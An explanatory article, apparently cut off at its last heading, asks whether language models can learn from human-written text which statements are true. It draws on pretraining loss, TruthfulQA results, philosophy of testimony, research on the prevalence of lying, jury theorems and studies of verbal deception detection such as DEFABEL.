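# Can language models learn from human-written text which statements are true?

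## What would count as a signal of truth in text?

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous collection of documents (the training corpus) and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers (its parameters) so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, which uses example conversations and ratings of the model's answers.

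Nobody marks the sentences in a training corpus as true or false. Yet *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, starts from the point that the corpus limits what a model can state without looking anything up. For models to get facts right, something in the text has to help them.

Few developers publish their training corpora. The Allen Institute for AI does, and its report *Olmo 3* (2025) gives a fair idea of what a training corpus contains. Of 5.93 trillion tokens, 76.1% come from web pages gathered by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web. Academic PDFs supply 13.6%, and code and mathematics make up most of the rest. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supply 0.04%, so the corpus has about 1,800 tokens from general web pages for every token from these two sources.

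The institute filters the web pages heavily, but not for accuracy. It began with 252.6 billion documents and removed spam, adult sites, garbled pages and text in languages other than English, which left about 39 billion. Removing copies and near-copies cut that to 9.7 billion. A small classifier then scored each page for quality. It had been trained with plain-language explanations and chatbot conversations as good examples, and a sample of ordinary web text as bad ones. A clear, well-organised explanation of something false would presumably score well. Removing copies also changes which claims are common. It reduces a false story that a thousand sites copied word for word to roughly one document, but doesn't reduce a myth that a thousand people retold in their own words.

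### What the training objective rewards

The usual pretraining objective is cross-entropy loss, which is the average, over the corpus, of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the text that came next. Suppose, hypothetically, that seven in ten writers who discuss whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis say it does, which is a myth, and three in ten say it doesn't. If the model puts probability *q* on the myth, its average loss is −0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*), which is smallest at *q* = 0.7. A model that shifted probability from there toward the true claim would have a higher loss, because the best value of *q* depends only on how often writers make each claim, not on whether the claim is true.

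This reasoning underlies what *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) calls the classic view, that a model tends to produce the most frequent statement whether or not it is true. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) adds that training text contains too few clear examples of error for models to learn the difference between fact and fiction well.

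But the classic view leaves out context. The model predicts each token from all the text before it, and the seven-to-three split will not hold in every setting. The denial may be far more common than the myth in a rheumatology textbook, while a page of folk remedies may contain only the myth. Any feature of the preceding text that helps predict which version comes next lowers the loss, so training rewards the model for learning to use it. Training does not reward truth itself, but it may strongly reward features that correlate with truth. Joshi and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a model may learn to recognise groups of reliable writers.

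Even a perfect signal of truth would leave many errors in place. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that a well-trained base model will make some errors even if its corpus contains none. They used the model's probabilities to classify plausible strings as valid or erroneous. If wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the probabilities are well calibrated, the model's error rate when generating text must be at least about twice its error rate in this classification. Their plainest example is birthdays, since no pattern links a person to a date. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A truth signal would not prevent these errors, but it could help with what Kalai and colleagues list separately as "garbage in, garbage out", where a model reproduces falsehoods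 from its corpus.

### Accuracy and honesty

A statement is factually accurate if it matches the world and honest if its author believes it, so it can be either one without the other. A grandmother who believes that cracking knuckles causes arthritis, and warns a child about it, is honest but wrong. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of an accurate but deceptive statement, in which someone who does not believe that the Earth revolves around the Sun writes that it does in order to seem informed.

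According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, the most common definition of lying requires the liar to believe the statement is false, but does not require it to actually be false.

This matters because much of the research on suspicious-looking text concerns lies. A cue that identified every lie would still miss the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, which people mostly repeat in good faith. Signs of honesty are evidence of accuracy only to the extent that sincere people tend to be right about the subject, and that varies a lot between train times and nutrition, for example.

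### A truth signal as a likelihood ratio

A truth signal is any feature of a text or its setting that makes a statement in it more or less likely to be true. The natural measure of its strength is a likelihood ratio: how often the feature accompanies true statements, divided by how often it accompanies false ones. A ratio of 1 means that the feature carries no information. Bayes' rule then says how far to move:

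odds of truth after seeing the cue = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 90% of the statements in some corpus are true, and that a certain cue appears in 60% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones. The ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The odds start at 9 to 1 and rise to 13.5 to 1, which is a probability of about 93%. Counting out 1,000 statements gives the same answer:

| | True | False | Share true |
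|---|---|---|---|
| Cue present | 540 | 40 | 93.1% |
| Cue absent | 360 | 60 | 85.7% |
| All statements | 900 | 100 | 90.0% |

A cue that raises the probability of truth from 90% to 93% is weak, but several such cues add up. Three independent cues of this strength have a combined likelihood ratio of about 3.4, which raises the probability from 90% to nearly 97%. Real cues are seldom independent (careful spelling, a formal tone and footnotes tend to appear together), so the actual gain from combining them is smaller.

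Weak cues are much less useful where the false version of a claim is the usual one. If only one in ten statements on a topic is true, a single cue with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises the probability that a statement is true from 10% to about 14%. Raising it above 50% would take six such cues, all independent and all favoring truth. So a signal could be real across a corpus as a whole and still fail on popular misconceptions, where people would most like it to work.

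Such features could be found in a statement's wording, its source, or its agreement with other statements. Wording includes style, hedging, precision and detail. Source means who published the text and where. For example, Joshi and colleagues contrast a claim about vaccine safety from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention with one from InfoWars, a site known for conspiracy theories. Agreement means how well a statement fits with the rest of the page and the corpus. A lone false claim may conflict with much of the other text, but one that belongs to a consistent story may not.

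### Learning, looking up, and looking inside

A model can draw on a document through pretraining or retrieval. During pretraining, the document slightly changes the model's parameters, but its text is not kept for the model to consult later. Its effects blend with those of billions of other documents, and the model has no record of which one taught it what. In retrieval, software finds documents when someone asks a question and puts their text in the model's input alongside the question, where the model can compare them, quote them and take their sources into account. People often confuse these two kinds of knowledge, a mistake covered in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026).

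*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why the difference matters with a model whose training data ended in September 2023. Even after the 2024 Paris games, the model will name Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. Its answer matches its training data but is no longer true. Retrieving newer text could correct the answer, but no signal of truth in the old data could. Studying how a chatbot handles pages it has just fetched therefore reveals little about what it learned in pretraining, and vice versa.

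Researchers can test whether a model has learned a signal of truth by questioning it or by looking inside it. The most common tool for looking inside is a linear probe. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers collect the activations for many statements they already know to be true or false, then fit one weight per number so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones. They test the weights on statements not used in the fitting. They keep the probe simple because a more powerful classifier might compute the answer from the activations even if the model doesn't represent it.

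Joshi and colleagues also used a probe, but to predict whether a model's answer would be true before the model gave it. They asked Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, questions about common misconceptions and recorded its activations before it answered. They trained the probe on half the questions, tested it on the other half, and repeated this over 20 random runs. If a probe beats chance, the activations contain something that correlates with truth. It takes further experiments to establish whether that something is truth itself and whether the model uses it.

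### TruthfulQA and imitated falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the best-known attempt to question models directly, tests whether they repeat false things that people commonly write. Lin, Hilton and Evans call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is highly likely given the training text. They wrote 817 questions, in 38 categories, that some people would get wrong because of a mistaken belief. They chose 437 of these by testing candidates on GPT-3, OpenAI's large model at the time, and discarding any that it reliably answered correctly. They wrote the other 380 without testing them first.

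An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed. This criterion measures accuracy, as defined above, regardless of what the model "believes". The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged true answers, was truthful on 58% of questions. A person with internet access answered 250 of the questions and was truthful on 94% of them.

Bigger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave the useless answer that you smash a mirror, while the largest said that you will have seven years of bad luck. GPT-Neo/J, a family of models that played no part in choosing the questions, showed the same decline, which suggests that the result did not arise only because the questions had been picked partly to trip up GPT-3. Odd phrasing is also an unlikely cause, because bigger models did better when Lin and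 colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. The decline is what the knuckle arithmetic predicts, since a model that imitates the corpus better also imitates its myths better.

*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 update to the benchmark, reports that larger models now seem to do better, even among base models, and that the strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance. Base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, a sign, according to the update, that post-training substantially improves truthfulness.

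Post-training cannot explain the improvement among base models. Larger models might be better at recognising when a text is likely to continue accurately. However, Bang and colleagues consider TruthfulQA saturated because its questions have entered training data, and a model that has seen the answers can score well without a truth signal. The scores also closely follow general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024), an analysis of safety benchmarks, reports a correlation of 81.2% for chat models and 69.7% for base models. Rising scores alone do not show which explanation is correct.

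A high score also doesn't mean that misconceptions no longer cause problems in deployed models. *MedRedFlag* (2026) tested models on real health questions that rested on a false assumption. GPT-5 addressed the assumption in 88% of cases and accommodated it in 73%, so many replies must have done both.

The answer key also has problems. Bang and colleagues found that more than 200 answers, about a quarter of the test, could have been correct even though one standard scoring method marked them wrong. According to one official answer, recreational cannabis is illegal everywhere in Asia, but this was untrue for a time after Thailand decriminalised it.

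The multiple-choice versions also contain clues to the right answer. In the original, several wrong options were often paraphrases of one another, so a model could do well by choosing the odd one out. The creators' 2025 version offers one right and one wrong answer, but *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) showed that it contains clues too. A simple classifier, given only six surface features of each answer, such as its length and its count of negative words, told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time without seeing the question. The paper also cites an experiment from *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) in which a small language model, trained on the answer choices alone, reached 83%.

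The six features mostly detect negation. The questions invite a misconception, so the right answer is often some form of "no". If the classifier is about equally good on true and false answers, its 68.9% accuracy corresponds to a likelihood ratio of roughly 2.2, stronger than the cue in the worked example. But that ratio is specific to this set of questions, and there is no reason to expect "no" to signal truth across the web. Namjoo and colleagues have since released a pruned version of 476 question pairs, on which the same six features do barely better than chance.

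## Why might ordinary language track the truth?

In TruthfulQA, a "no" tends to mark a true answer only because of how people wrote the questions. Some philosophers have argued for a much more general link between words and facts, because people could not use a language, or even learn one, unless its speakers mostly told the truth. If so, the statements in any large body of text would be likely to be true, even before a reader looked for cues. But sincere speakers can be wrong, and people whose beliefs are mostly true may write down an unrepresentative few of them, so an argument that shows only that speakers are sincere, or that their beliefs are mostly true, does not show that most of what they write is true.

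### Convention and cooperation

A language, in the abstract, is a pairing of sentences with meanings. In "Languages and Language" (1975), the philosopher David Lewis asked what makes one such pairing the language of a particular group, and answered that it is a convention of truthfulness and trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, being truthful in this sense means uttering a sentence only if you believe what it means, and being trusting means believing what other people's sentences mean. Everyone in the group does both and expects the others to, and that expectation gives each of them a reason to continue, much as drivers keep to the left because they expect others to.

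The argument depends on speakers and hearers wanting broadly the same outcome. According to *Game Theory, Cheap Talk and Post-Truth Politics*, the core of Lewis's position is that truthful signalling follows from aligned interests. In *Communication Requires Common Interests or Differential Signal Costs*, Zack Davis gives an example where interests conflict. Every gazelle, even a slow one, would like to tell a cheetah that it is too fast to catch, so a cheetah would gain nothing by learning a signal that any gazelle could give. A very high leap does work as a signal, because a weak gazelle can't manage it. Davis adds that social penalties for lying can keep people honest even when their interests conflict, though this works better for claims that others can verify. Lewis's reasoning therefore supports trusting a train timetable much more than trusting a salesman's account of a used car.

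Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, objected that language doesn't need conventions. Bennett, in *Davidson Review*, reports that Davidson thought Lewis's reliance on regularity was the theory's weak point. But people could be truthful without conventions, so a different objection matters more here. Schwarz, in *Trust and Dyadic Conventions*, points out that if you and I share Lewis's convention, I can expect you to say "it's raining" only when you believe it. To conclude that it is raining, I must also think that you are a good judge of the weather, because the convention only gives me reason to expect honesty.

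A working language may need its sentences to correlate with the facts, but this doesn't require most of them to be true. Davis argues that no language could consist mostly of lies, since nobody could then learn what its sentences were supposed to mean. A commenter on the post offered a counterexample in which speakers describe a rock's colour truthfully 40% of the time and otherwise pick a false colour at random. Suppose there are ten equally common colours. Speakers then say "red" of 40% of red rocks and about 6.7% of other rocks, which is a likelihood ratio of 6. Most descriptions are false, but hearing "red" still raises the probability that the rock is red from 10% to 40%.

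In *Logic and Conversation*, the British philosopher Paul Grice (1975) compared conversation to mending a car together, in which each person expects useful help from the other. His maxim of quality tells speakers to try to make their contribution true. They should not say what they believe to be false or what they lack adequate evidence for. The evidence requirement goes beyond Lewis, since people who check before speaking will be right more often than people who are merely sincere. Grice wondered whether quality belonged on the same list as relevance or brevity, because the other maxims seem to matter only once hearers assume that speakers obey this one.

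Grice gave what he called a dull answer to why speakers follow his conversational maxims, which is that they learn to in childhood and that telling the truth is much easier than inventing lies. He hoped to show that anyone who cares about exchanging information has reason to follow the maxims, but he was not certain that this could be done. He also considered treating conversation as a tacit contract, but gave this up because too many exchanges, such as quarrels and letter writing, fit it badly. This makes the argument harder to extend to text, especially to web pages, because their authors seldom know who will read them, while a letter at least has a known recipient who can write back.

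### Davidson's principle of charity

"Radical Interpretation" (1973) gives Davidson's own argument, which doesn't depend on speakers' motives. In it, an interpreter meets people whose language she doesn't know at all. A rabbit runs past and someone shouts "Gavagai!" She can't tell from the shout alone what the word means, because what people say depends on both what their words mean and what they believe. The word could mean "rabbit", or it could mean "fox" and the speaker could have mistaken the rabbit for a fox.

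According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, an interpreter works out what a speaker means by assuming that the speaker reasons logically and believes what the interpreter would believe in the speaker's position. Philosophers call these assumptions the principle of charity. Without them, the interpreter could not assign any meanings to the speaker's words, and so would have no grounds for calling the speaker mistaken. The interpreter can only identify an error against a background of beliefs that she takes to be true. For example, someone who thinks that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis must know a good deal about knuckles, or the belief would not be about knuckles.

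One worry is that the interpreter and the speaker could share a mistake, since charity makes the interpreter read the speaker as agreeing with her. Others reject the thought experiment itself. Like Davidson's critics Ernie Lepore and Kirk Ludwig, Rawling argues that radical interpretation is impossible.

Even if the argument succeeds, it has limits for text. Charity applies most strongly to sentences about what speaker and interpreter can both see, such as "there goes a rabbit". When sentences are further from observation, the interpreter has more freedom to attribute an error if the speaker's history makes that error reasonable. Many popular misconceptions are about medicine, history or law, where few people have observed the facts. Charity also concerns everything a person believes, including countless dull beliefs they will never express, so it doesn't establish how often the sentences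 people choose to write are true.

### Reid, Hume and Coady on testimony

Philosophers use "testimony" for anything one person tells another, not only in court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* discusses whether testimony is a basic source of justification or derives its justification from perception, memory and inference. The dispute goes back to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosophers David Hume and Thomas Reid.

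Hume wrote that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony (quoted in Gelfert, *Testimony*, 2018). But he thought we should trust testimony only because we have found that reports usually match the facts. For example, someone who has often checked the weather after a forecast has evidence about how reliable forecasts are. On this view, how much we trust each kind of report should depend on how accurate such reports have been.

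Reid replied in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) that people have two natural dispositions, one to tell the truth and one to believe what others tell them. His best evidence was that small children believe nearly everything they are told and learn from experience to be more careful. If trust came from experience, it should be weakest in early childhood and grow as children gather evidence.

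The philosopher C. A. J. Coady revived Reid's side in *Testimony: A Philosophical Study* (1992). He argued that Hume's position faces a dilemma. If the experience that supports testimony is the hearer's own, there is far too little of it, because each person has checked only a tiny fraction of what they have heard about geography, history or medicine. If it is humanity's common experience, the hearer knows about it only through testimony, and the argument is circular. According to Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, Coady concluded that testimony is an irreducible source of knowledge, in many respects on a par with perception and memory.

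Coady also argued that if a community's reports had no connection with the facts, visitors could never work out what the words meant or recognise the utterances as reports. His argument resembles Davidson's, and the rock example limits it in the same way, because 40% accuracy can be enough for a visitor to learn the colour words.

The British philosopher Elizabeth Fricker raised a different objection. In "Against Gullibility" (1994), she argued that hearers should watch for signs that a speaker is insincere or incompetent, rather than simply accept what they hear. Reid and Coady may well be right that nobody could learn a language or grow up without first trusting other people. But a right to believe people by default doesn't establish how often they are correct, and an adult who has learned that bus timetables are more reliable than horoscopes would be foolish to ignore the difference. Hume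 seems right on that point, so finding out how accurate speech is means counting how often what people say is true.

### How often people lie

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, has done much of the counting. His truth-default theory makes a psychological claim similar to Reid's. Levine (2014) proposed that people tend to presume that what others tell them is basically honest, and that this presumption benefits the individual and the species by making communication efficient. In *When to believe lies*, an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, Levine writes that without it people would get bogged down checking every piece of information they received. The presumption is beneficial only if most messages are honest, so the theory also predicts that lies are fairly rare.

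Serota, Levine and Boster (2010), in *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. Sixty percent reported none, and 5% told almost half of the lies. Serota, Levine and Docan-Morgan (2021) then followed 632 people for 91 days and recorded 116,366 lies, an average of about two per person per day. Lies made up 7% of all communication. Participants described almost 90% of them as little white lies, so more serious lies made up under 1% of communication. About three-quarters of the participants lied infrequently throughout. Levine observes in *A Few Prolific Liars* that most people lie less often than the average person, because a few very frequent liars pull the average up.

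These figures depend on people reporting their own lies honestly. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that 24.4% of a British sample said they didn't lie on a typical day, compared with 59.9% of an American sample. The British may lie more, admit to more of their lies, or count more things as lies. Serota and Levine respond that self-reports have usually correlated well with more objective measures. Even if the true rate of lying were double the reported rate, a large majority of everyday messages would still be honest.

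The concentration of lies among a few people is more troubling for written text than for conversation. A habitual liar can talk to only so many people but can write a great deal online. Suppose that everyone starts out writing the same amount and that 5% of writers produce half of the lies. If those writers then produced ten times as much text and lied at the same rate per message, the share of lies in all text would nearly quadruple. None of the surveys measured how much the frequent liars publish.

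### From sincere speech to true text

Much false writing involves no lying. Simpson (1992), in *Lying, Liars and Language*, argues that a lie requires both intentional untruthfulness and an insincere appeal to the hearer's trust. A novelist makes no such appeal, and a novel can be full of false sentences without misleading anyone who knows it is a novel. Irony works by making the falsehood obvious. In Grice's terms, the speaker flouts the maxim of quality, and the hearer looks for what the speaker really means. Someone who writes "lovely weather" in a storm is truthfully telling readers that the weather is bad.

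Politeness is another exception, because it can lead people to lie. If nearly nine in ten lies are white lies, we should expect people to be least honest when kindness or custom calls for praise. These occasions produce plenty of text, such as thank-you letters, obituaries and job references.

Surveys of lying also miss what the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt described in *On Bullshit* (1986). For Frankfurt, a liar keeps track of the truth in order to lead others away from it, whereas a bullshitter does not care whether what they say is true. Bullshitters may not believe that what they say is false, in which case they are not lying by the usual definition, and they may even be right by luck. They violate Grice's demand for evidence more clearly than his rule against saying what one believes false. A commenter on Davis's post makes a related point about politics, that a person who writes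 that fraud decided an election may mainly be declaring which side they support. Such a statement can spread whether or not the people making it have looked at any evidence.

Shared error may be a bigger problem than any of these, because it would remain even if everyone were honest. People who repeat the knuckle myth in good faith, for example, are fully obeying Lewis's convention. None of the arguments above rules out a false belief that a whole community sincerely holds, and Davidson's explicitly allows for one when the error is understandable.

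Text also omits many truths. Under Grice's maxims of quantity, speakers should be as informative as the occasion requires and no more so, although he doubted that the second part was needed, since relevance might already cover it. In his example, a man who is asked how a friend is getting on at a bank replies that the friend likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The remark about prison is true, but because it should go without saying, the hearer wonders whether the friend is dishonest. So people mostly leave such truths out, as newspapers do when they report plane crashes but not safe landings.

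This selection can considerably weaken the link between true belief and true text. Suppose someone has 1,000 beliefs, 990 of them true. Most of the true ones are too obvious to mention, but the ten false ones concern disputed or surprising subjects, and he states each of them 20 times as often as the average true one. He will then write 200 false statements for every 990 true ones, so only 83% of his statements are true even though 99% of his beliefs are. The factor of 20 is invented, but it seems plausible that people state their false beliefs more often than their true ones, since they tend to write about what others might not already know or accept.

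Writing also has some advantages over speech. Authors have time to check what they write, editors can correct it, and published mistakes stay available for others to find. Where readers can verify a claim and the author has a reputation to lose, Davis's point about penalties suggests that text could be more honest than conversation. Together, these considerations make it reasonable to expect most plain factual statements in print to be true, especially on matters that are easy to check, but they don't justify much confidence about any particular disputed claim.

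### Many reporters, few sources

A group of people can be reliable even if its members are not. The French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem to this effect in 1785, and *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) places it at the centre of the case that crowds can be wise. Suppose several people answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with the same probability above one half, and their errors are independent. Then the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

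For 11 reporters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right if at least six of them are. The probability is

P = Σ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to k = 11,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k reporters out of 11. This comes to about 75%. With 101 reporters it is about 98%. The theorem also works in reverse: if each reporter is right only 40% of the time, as might happen with a popular misconception, a majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time, and a larger group does worse.

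Now suppose that ten of the 11 simply copy the eleventh. They all give the same answer, which is right 60% of the time, and adding a thousand more copies changes nothing. Partial copying can be just as bad. If six of the 11 copy one source and the other five work independently, the six always form a majority, so the group is right 60% of the time. A majority of the five independent reporters alone would be right 68% of the time, so including the six copiers makes the group less accurate.

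Reporters can lose independence even without copying each other, because people who never communicate may still have read the same textbook or fallen for the same misleading appearance. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) call the independence premise "notoriously violated" and replace the theorem's conclusion with a more modest one, that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, find a tension between the theorem's two premises. To make the reporters' errors independent, we have to hold fixed the evidence they share. But then we can no longer assume that each reporter is right more than half the time, because on some questions the shared evidence is misleading.

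Suppose that reporters share the same evidence, which is good on 80% of questions and misleading on the other 20%. Each reporter is right 70% of the time when the evidence is good and 20% of the time when it is misleading, so each is still right 60% of the time overall. Adding reporters helps at first, but the majority's accuracy can never exceed 80%, because a large group will almost always get the misleading questions wrong.

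| Number of reporters | Independent errors | All copy one source | Shared evidence misleads on a fifth of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 60% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 60% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 60% | 80% |

With 11 reporters, the shared evidence hardly makes a difference, but with 101 it lowers accuracy by 18 percentage points. The problem is therefore easiest to overlook in small groups and matters most in very large ones, such as the web.

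Statisticians have a similar result for numerical estimates. If *n* reports are equally precise and their errors have a correlation of *ρ* (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), their average is as precise as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent reports. With a correlation of only 0.1, the average of a thousand or even a million reports is about as precise as the average of ten independent ones.

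It also matters whether speakers make the same mistakes. The speakers who describe a rock truthfully 40% of the time and otherwise choose one of nine false colours at random rarely tell the same lie. If two of them independently say "red", the probability that the rock is red is 80%, and if three do, it is 96%, although each speaker is usually wrong. If the liars instead agreed on one false colour for each rock, 40% of statements would still be true, but about 60% would name that false colour, and in a large sample the majority would nearly always be wrong.

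Copying a claim on the web takes almost no effort, while checking it may take hours or a laboratory. The number of pages that make a claim may therefore depend more on how much people like repeating it than on how many found it to be true. Removing duplicate pages from a training corpus corrects only for word-for-word copying. When two manuscripts of an ancient text contain the same odd mistake, editors infer that both descend from one earlier copy and count them as a single piece of evidence. When people retell a false claim in their own words, their versions may contain no such sign of a shared source.

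## Does false or insincere writing look different from true writing?

If the number of pages that repeat a claim is poor evidence of its truth, their wording might be better evidence. A page has a style even if it lacks an author or date. But most research on this is about lies rather than honest mistakes.

### Why lying might leave traces

Lying may be harder than telling the truth, because a liar has to suppress the truth, invent an alternative and keep it consistent. *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets* (Borgese, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) summarises this idea, which is called cognitive load theory. If it is right, lies should be shorter and simpler. Velutharambath and colleagues list the cues researchers usually look for, including fewer "exclusive" words such as "but" and "without", which draw distinctions, and more motion verbs such as "walk" and "go",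 because plain actions are easy to string together.

Liars may also want to distance themselves from what they say, out of guilt or to avoid blame. If so, we would expect them to use "I" and "my" less, talk more about other people, and hedge more.

According to the theory of reality monitoring, true accounts should contain more sights, sounds, places and times than invented ones, because someone who remembers an event has more of this detail to draw on. The verifiability approach makes the narrower prediction that liars avoid details others could check, because they know someone might. An honest driver might mention paying by card at a named petrol station at 9:15, whereas a liar might say only that he drove around for a while.

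Someone who repeats in good faith the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis isn't suppressing the truth or trying to avoid blame, so their writing shouldn't show signs of cognitive load or distancing. Checkable detail is a more promising cue for sincere mistakes, because a false statement that gives a name, a place and a time is easier to catch even if its author believed it.

### The early evidence

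In *Lying Words*, Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues (2003) tested several of these predictions with a program that counts words in psychological categories. They collected 568 texts from 287 American students in five experiments. In three of these, students argued for their real view on abortion and for the opposite view, on video, in typing or in handwriting. In the fourth, they described people they liked and disliked, sometimes pretending to feel the opposite. In the fifth, half the students took a dollar from a book, and all the students denied taking it when questioned by an interrogator.

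Newman and colleagues correctly predicted that liars would use fewer first-person pronouns and exclusive words (such as "but" and "except"), and more motion verbs and negative emotion words. Liars also used fewer third-person pronouns, although the theory that liars distance themselves from their statements does not predict this. An equation using these five categories correctly classified 61% of all the texts and 67% of those about abortion. Human judges correctly classified 52% of the abortion texts.

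However, Newman and colleagues had fitted that equation to the same texts they tested it on. In a stricter test, they built an equation from four experiments and applied it to the fifth, doing this for each experiment in turn. Accuracy was 59%, 59% and 67% on the abortion experiments, 53% on the descriptions of people and 48% on the mock theft, which works out at about 58% overall. In the mock theft, liars said "I" more often than honest students did.

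Other studies also found cues that were the opposite of what theories of lying predict. *On lying and being lied to* analysed 242 online chats and found that liars used fewer self-references, as the distancing theory predicts. But they also wrote more words overall, when cognitive load theory predicts fewer, and more sensory words, when reality monitoring predicts fewer.

Bella DePaulo and colleagues combined 1,338 estimates of how 158 verbal and nonverbal cues relate to lying in *Cues to deception* (2003). On average, liars were less forthcoming, and their stories were less compelling and had fewer ordinary imperfections. But many cues had little or no link to lying. The cues were clearer when people had a strong motive to succeed, especially one that involved their identity rather than money.

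People find lies hard to detect, as we would expect from such weak cues. Bond and DePaulo (2006) pooled 206 studies with more than 24,000 judges, who were right about 54% of the time when guessing would have given 50%. In *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), Hartwig and Bond concluded that people fail mainly because the cues are weak, rather than because they look for the wrong ones.

Computers seemed to do far better on fake reviews. Ott and colleagues (2011) took 400 five-star reviews of Chicago hotels from TripAdvisor and paid people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to write 400 fake ones. Their best classifier, which used word pairs and psychological word categories, was right almost 90% of the time, compared with about 62% for the best of three human judges. Genuine reviewers wrote more about the hotel's layout and location, which fits reality monitoring,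 but fake reviewers used "I" more, which contradicts distancing.

The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from crowd workers, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise where a review came from, as Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) point out in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*. A quarter of the 289 reports they examined used these reviews or a later set by the same group. When Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) tested a classifier that used word pairs on reviews that Yelp's filter had flagged as suspicious, it was only about 68% accurate, though the filter also makes mistakes.

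### DEFABEL: the same task for honest and dishonest writers

Velutharambath and colleagues suspected that quirks in how the data was collected explained much of the earlier success. They built DEFABEL, three collections of short arguments in which a text counts as deceptive if its author doesn't believe the position it defends, even if that position is correct.

Researchers surveyed 161 people about 50 questions from TruthfulQA and kept the 30 topics on which beliefs varied most. For the first collection, 171 German speakers argued for assigned claims and then reported whether they believed them. They wrote 1,031 texts, of which 643 were deceptive.

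People who argue for a claim may come to believe it, which would make the labels unreliable. So for the second collection, 526 German speakers each began by choosing, from a set of ten, the statement they believed most strongly. They confirmed the choice and gave reasons for it, then wrote one argument for the statement and one for its opposite, in random order. Velutharambath and colleagues raised the stakes by promising a bonus for convincing arguments and telling participants that the texts would appear in a public forum. After they discarded unusable responses, including some apparently written by text generators, 968 texts remained. The same procedure with 422 English speakers in Britain gave 804. Exactly half of the texts in each of these collections are deceptive.

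Velutharambath and colleagues measured more than 50 cues in each text. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no cue that correlated significantly with deception in any of the three collections. The largest correlations were around 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

They then analysed four English datasets from other researchers and did find some statistically significant cues, but these were weak and differed between datasets. A standard "authenticity" score was higher for honest texts in two sets of opinion essays, but very slightly higher for lies in a set of single sentences. Words about perception and space, which reality monitoring links to truth, were more common in lies when people described their plans for the coming week. Perhaps the theory fails there because people describing future events can't draw on memories of them.

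The researchers also trained four classifiers on the cues and fine-tuned a language model on the raw text, then tested all of them on topics left out of training.

| Dataset | Texts | Accuracy using cues | Accuracy of fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFABEL, first German | 1,031 | 52–58% | 57% |
| DEFABEL, second German | 968 | 46–53% | 55% |
| DEFABEL, English | 804 | 47–53% | 53% |
| Opinions on moral issues | 2,500 | 71–74% | 78% |
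| Opinions on moral issues and friends | 1,200 | 57–66% | 62% |
| Plans for the coming week | 1,640 | 62–63% | 70% |
| Single sentences on any topic | 7,168 | 58% | 72% |

Guessing scores about 50%, except on the first German collection, where always answering "deceptive" scores 57%. So neither the cues nor the fine-tuned model did meaningfully better than guessing on DEFABEL.

With a simple prompt, the four chat models that Velutharambath and colleagues tested labelled most arguments honest and caught only 4% to 15% of the deceptive English ones in the test set. More detailed prompts changed how often the models labelled arguments deceptive but did not make them much more accurate, and larger models such as GPT-4o did no better. The prompt told the models to judge intent, but the explanations that one of them, Mistral, gave for its mistaken labels were mostly about factual correctness. Mistral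 also judged factual correctness poorly. It described an argument that camels' humps store water as clear and accurate, though the humps store fat.

With 804 texts, the margin of error on a correlation is about 0.07, so the English collection rules out strong cues but not weak ones. The participants also had little at stake. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest that persuasive writing may hide the signs of lying, since a debater who defends an assigned position uses much the same techniques as a liar. They don't claim the result extends to courtrooms or fraud investigations. But a lot of text on the web is persuasive writing by people who risk little, so DEFABEL probably resembles a training corpus more than an interrogation does.

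### Do any cues transfer?

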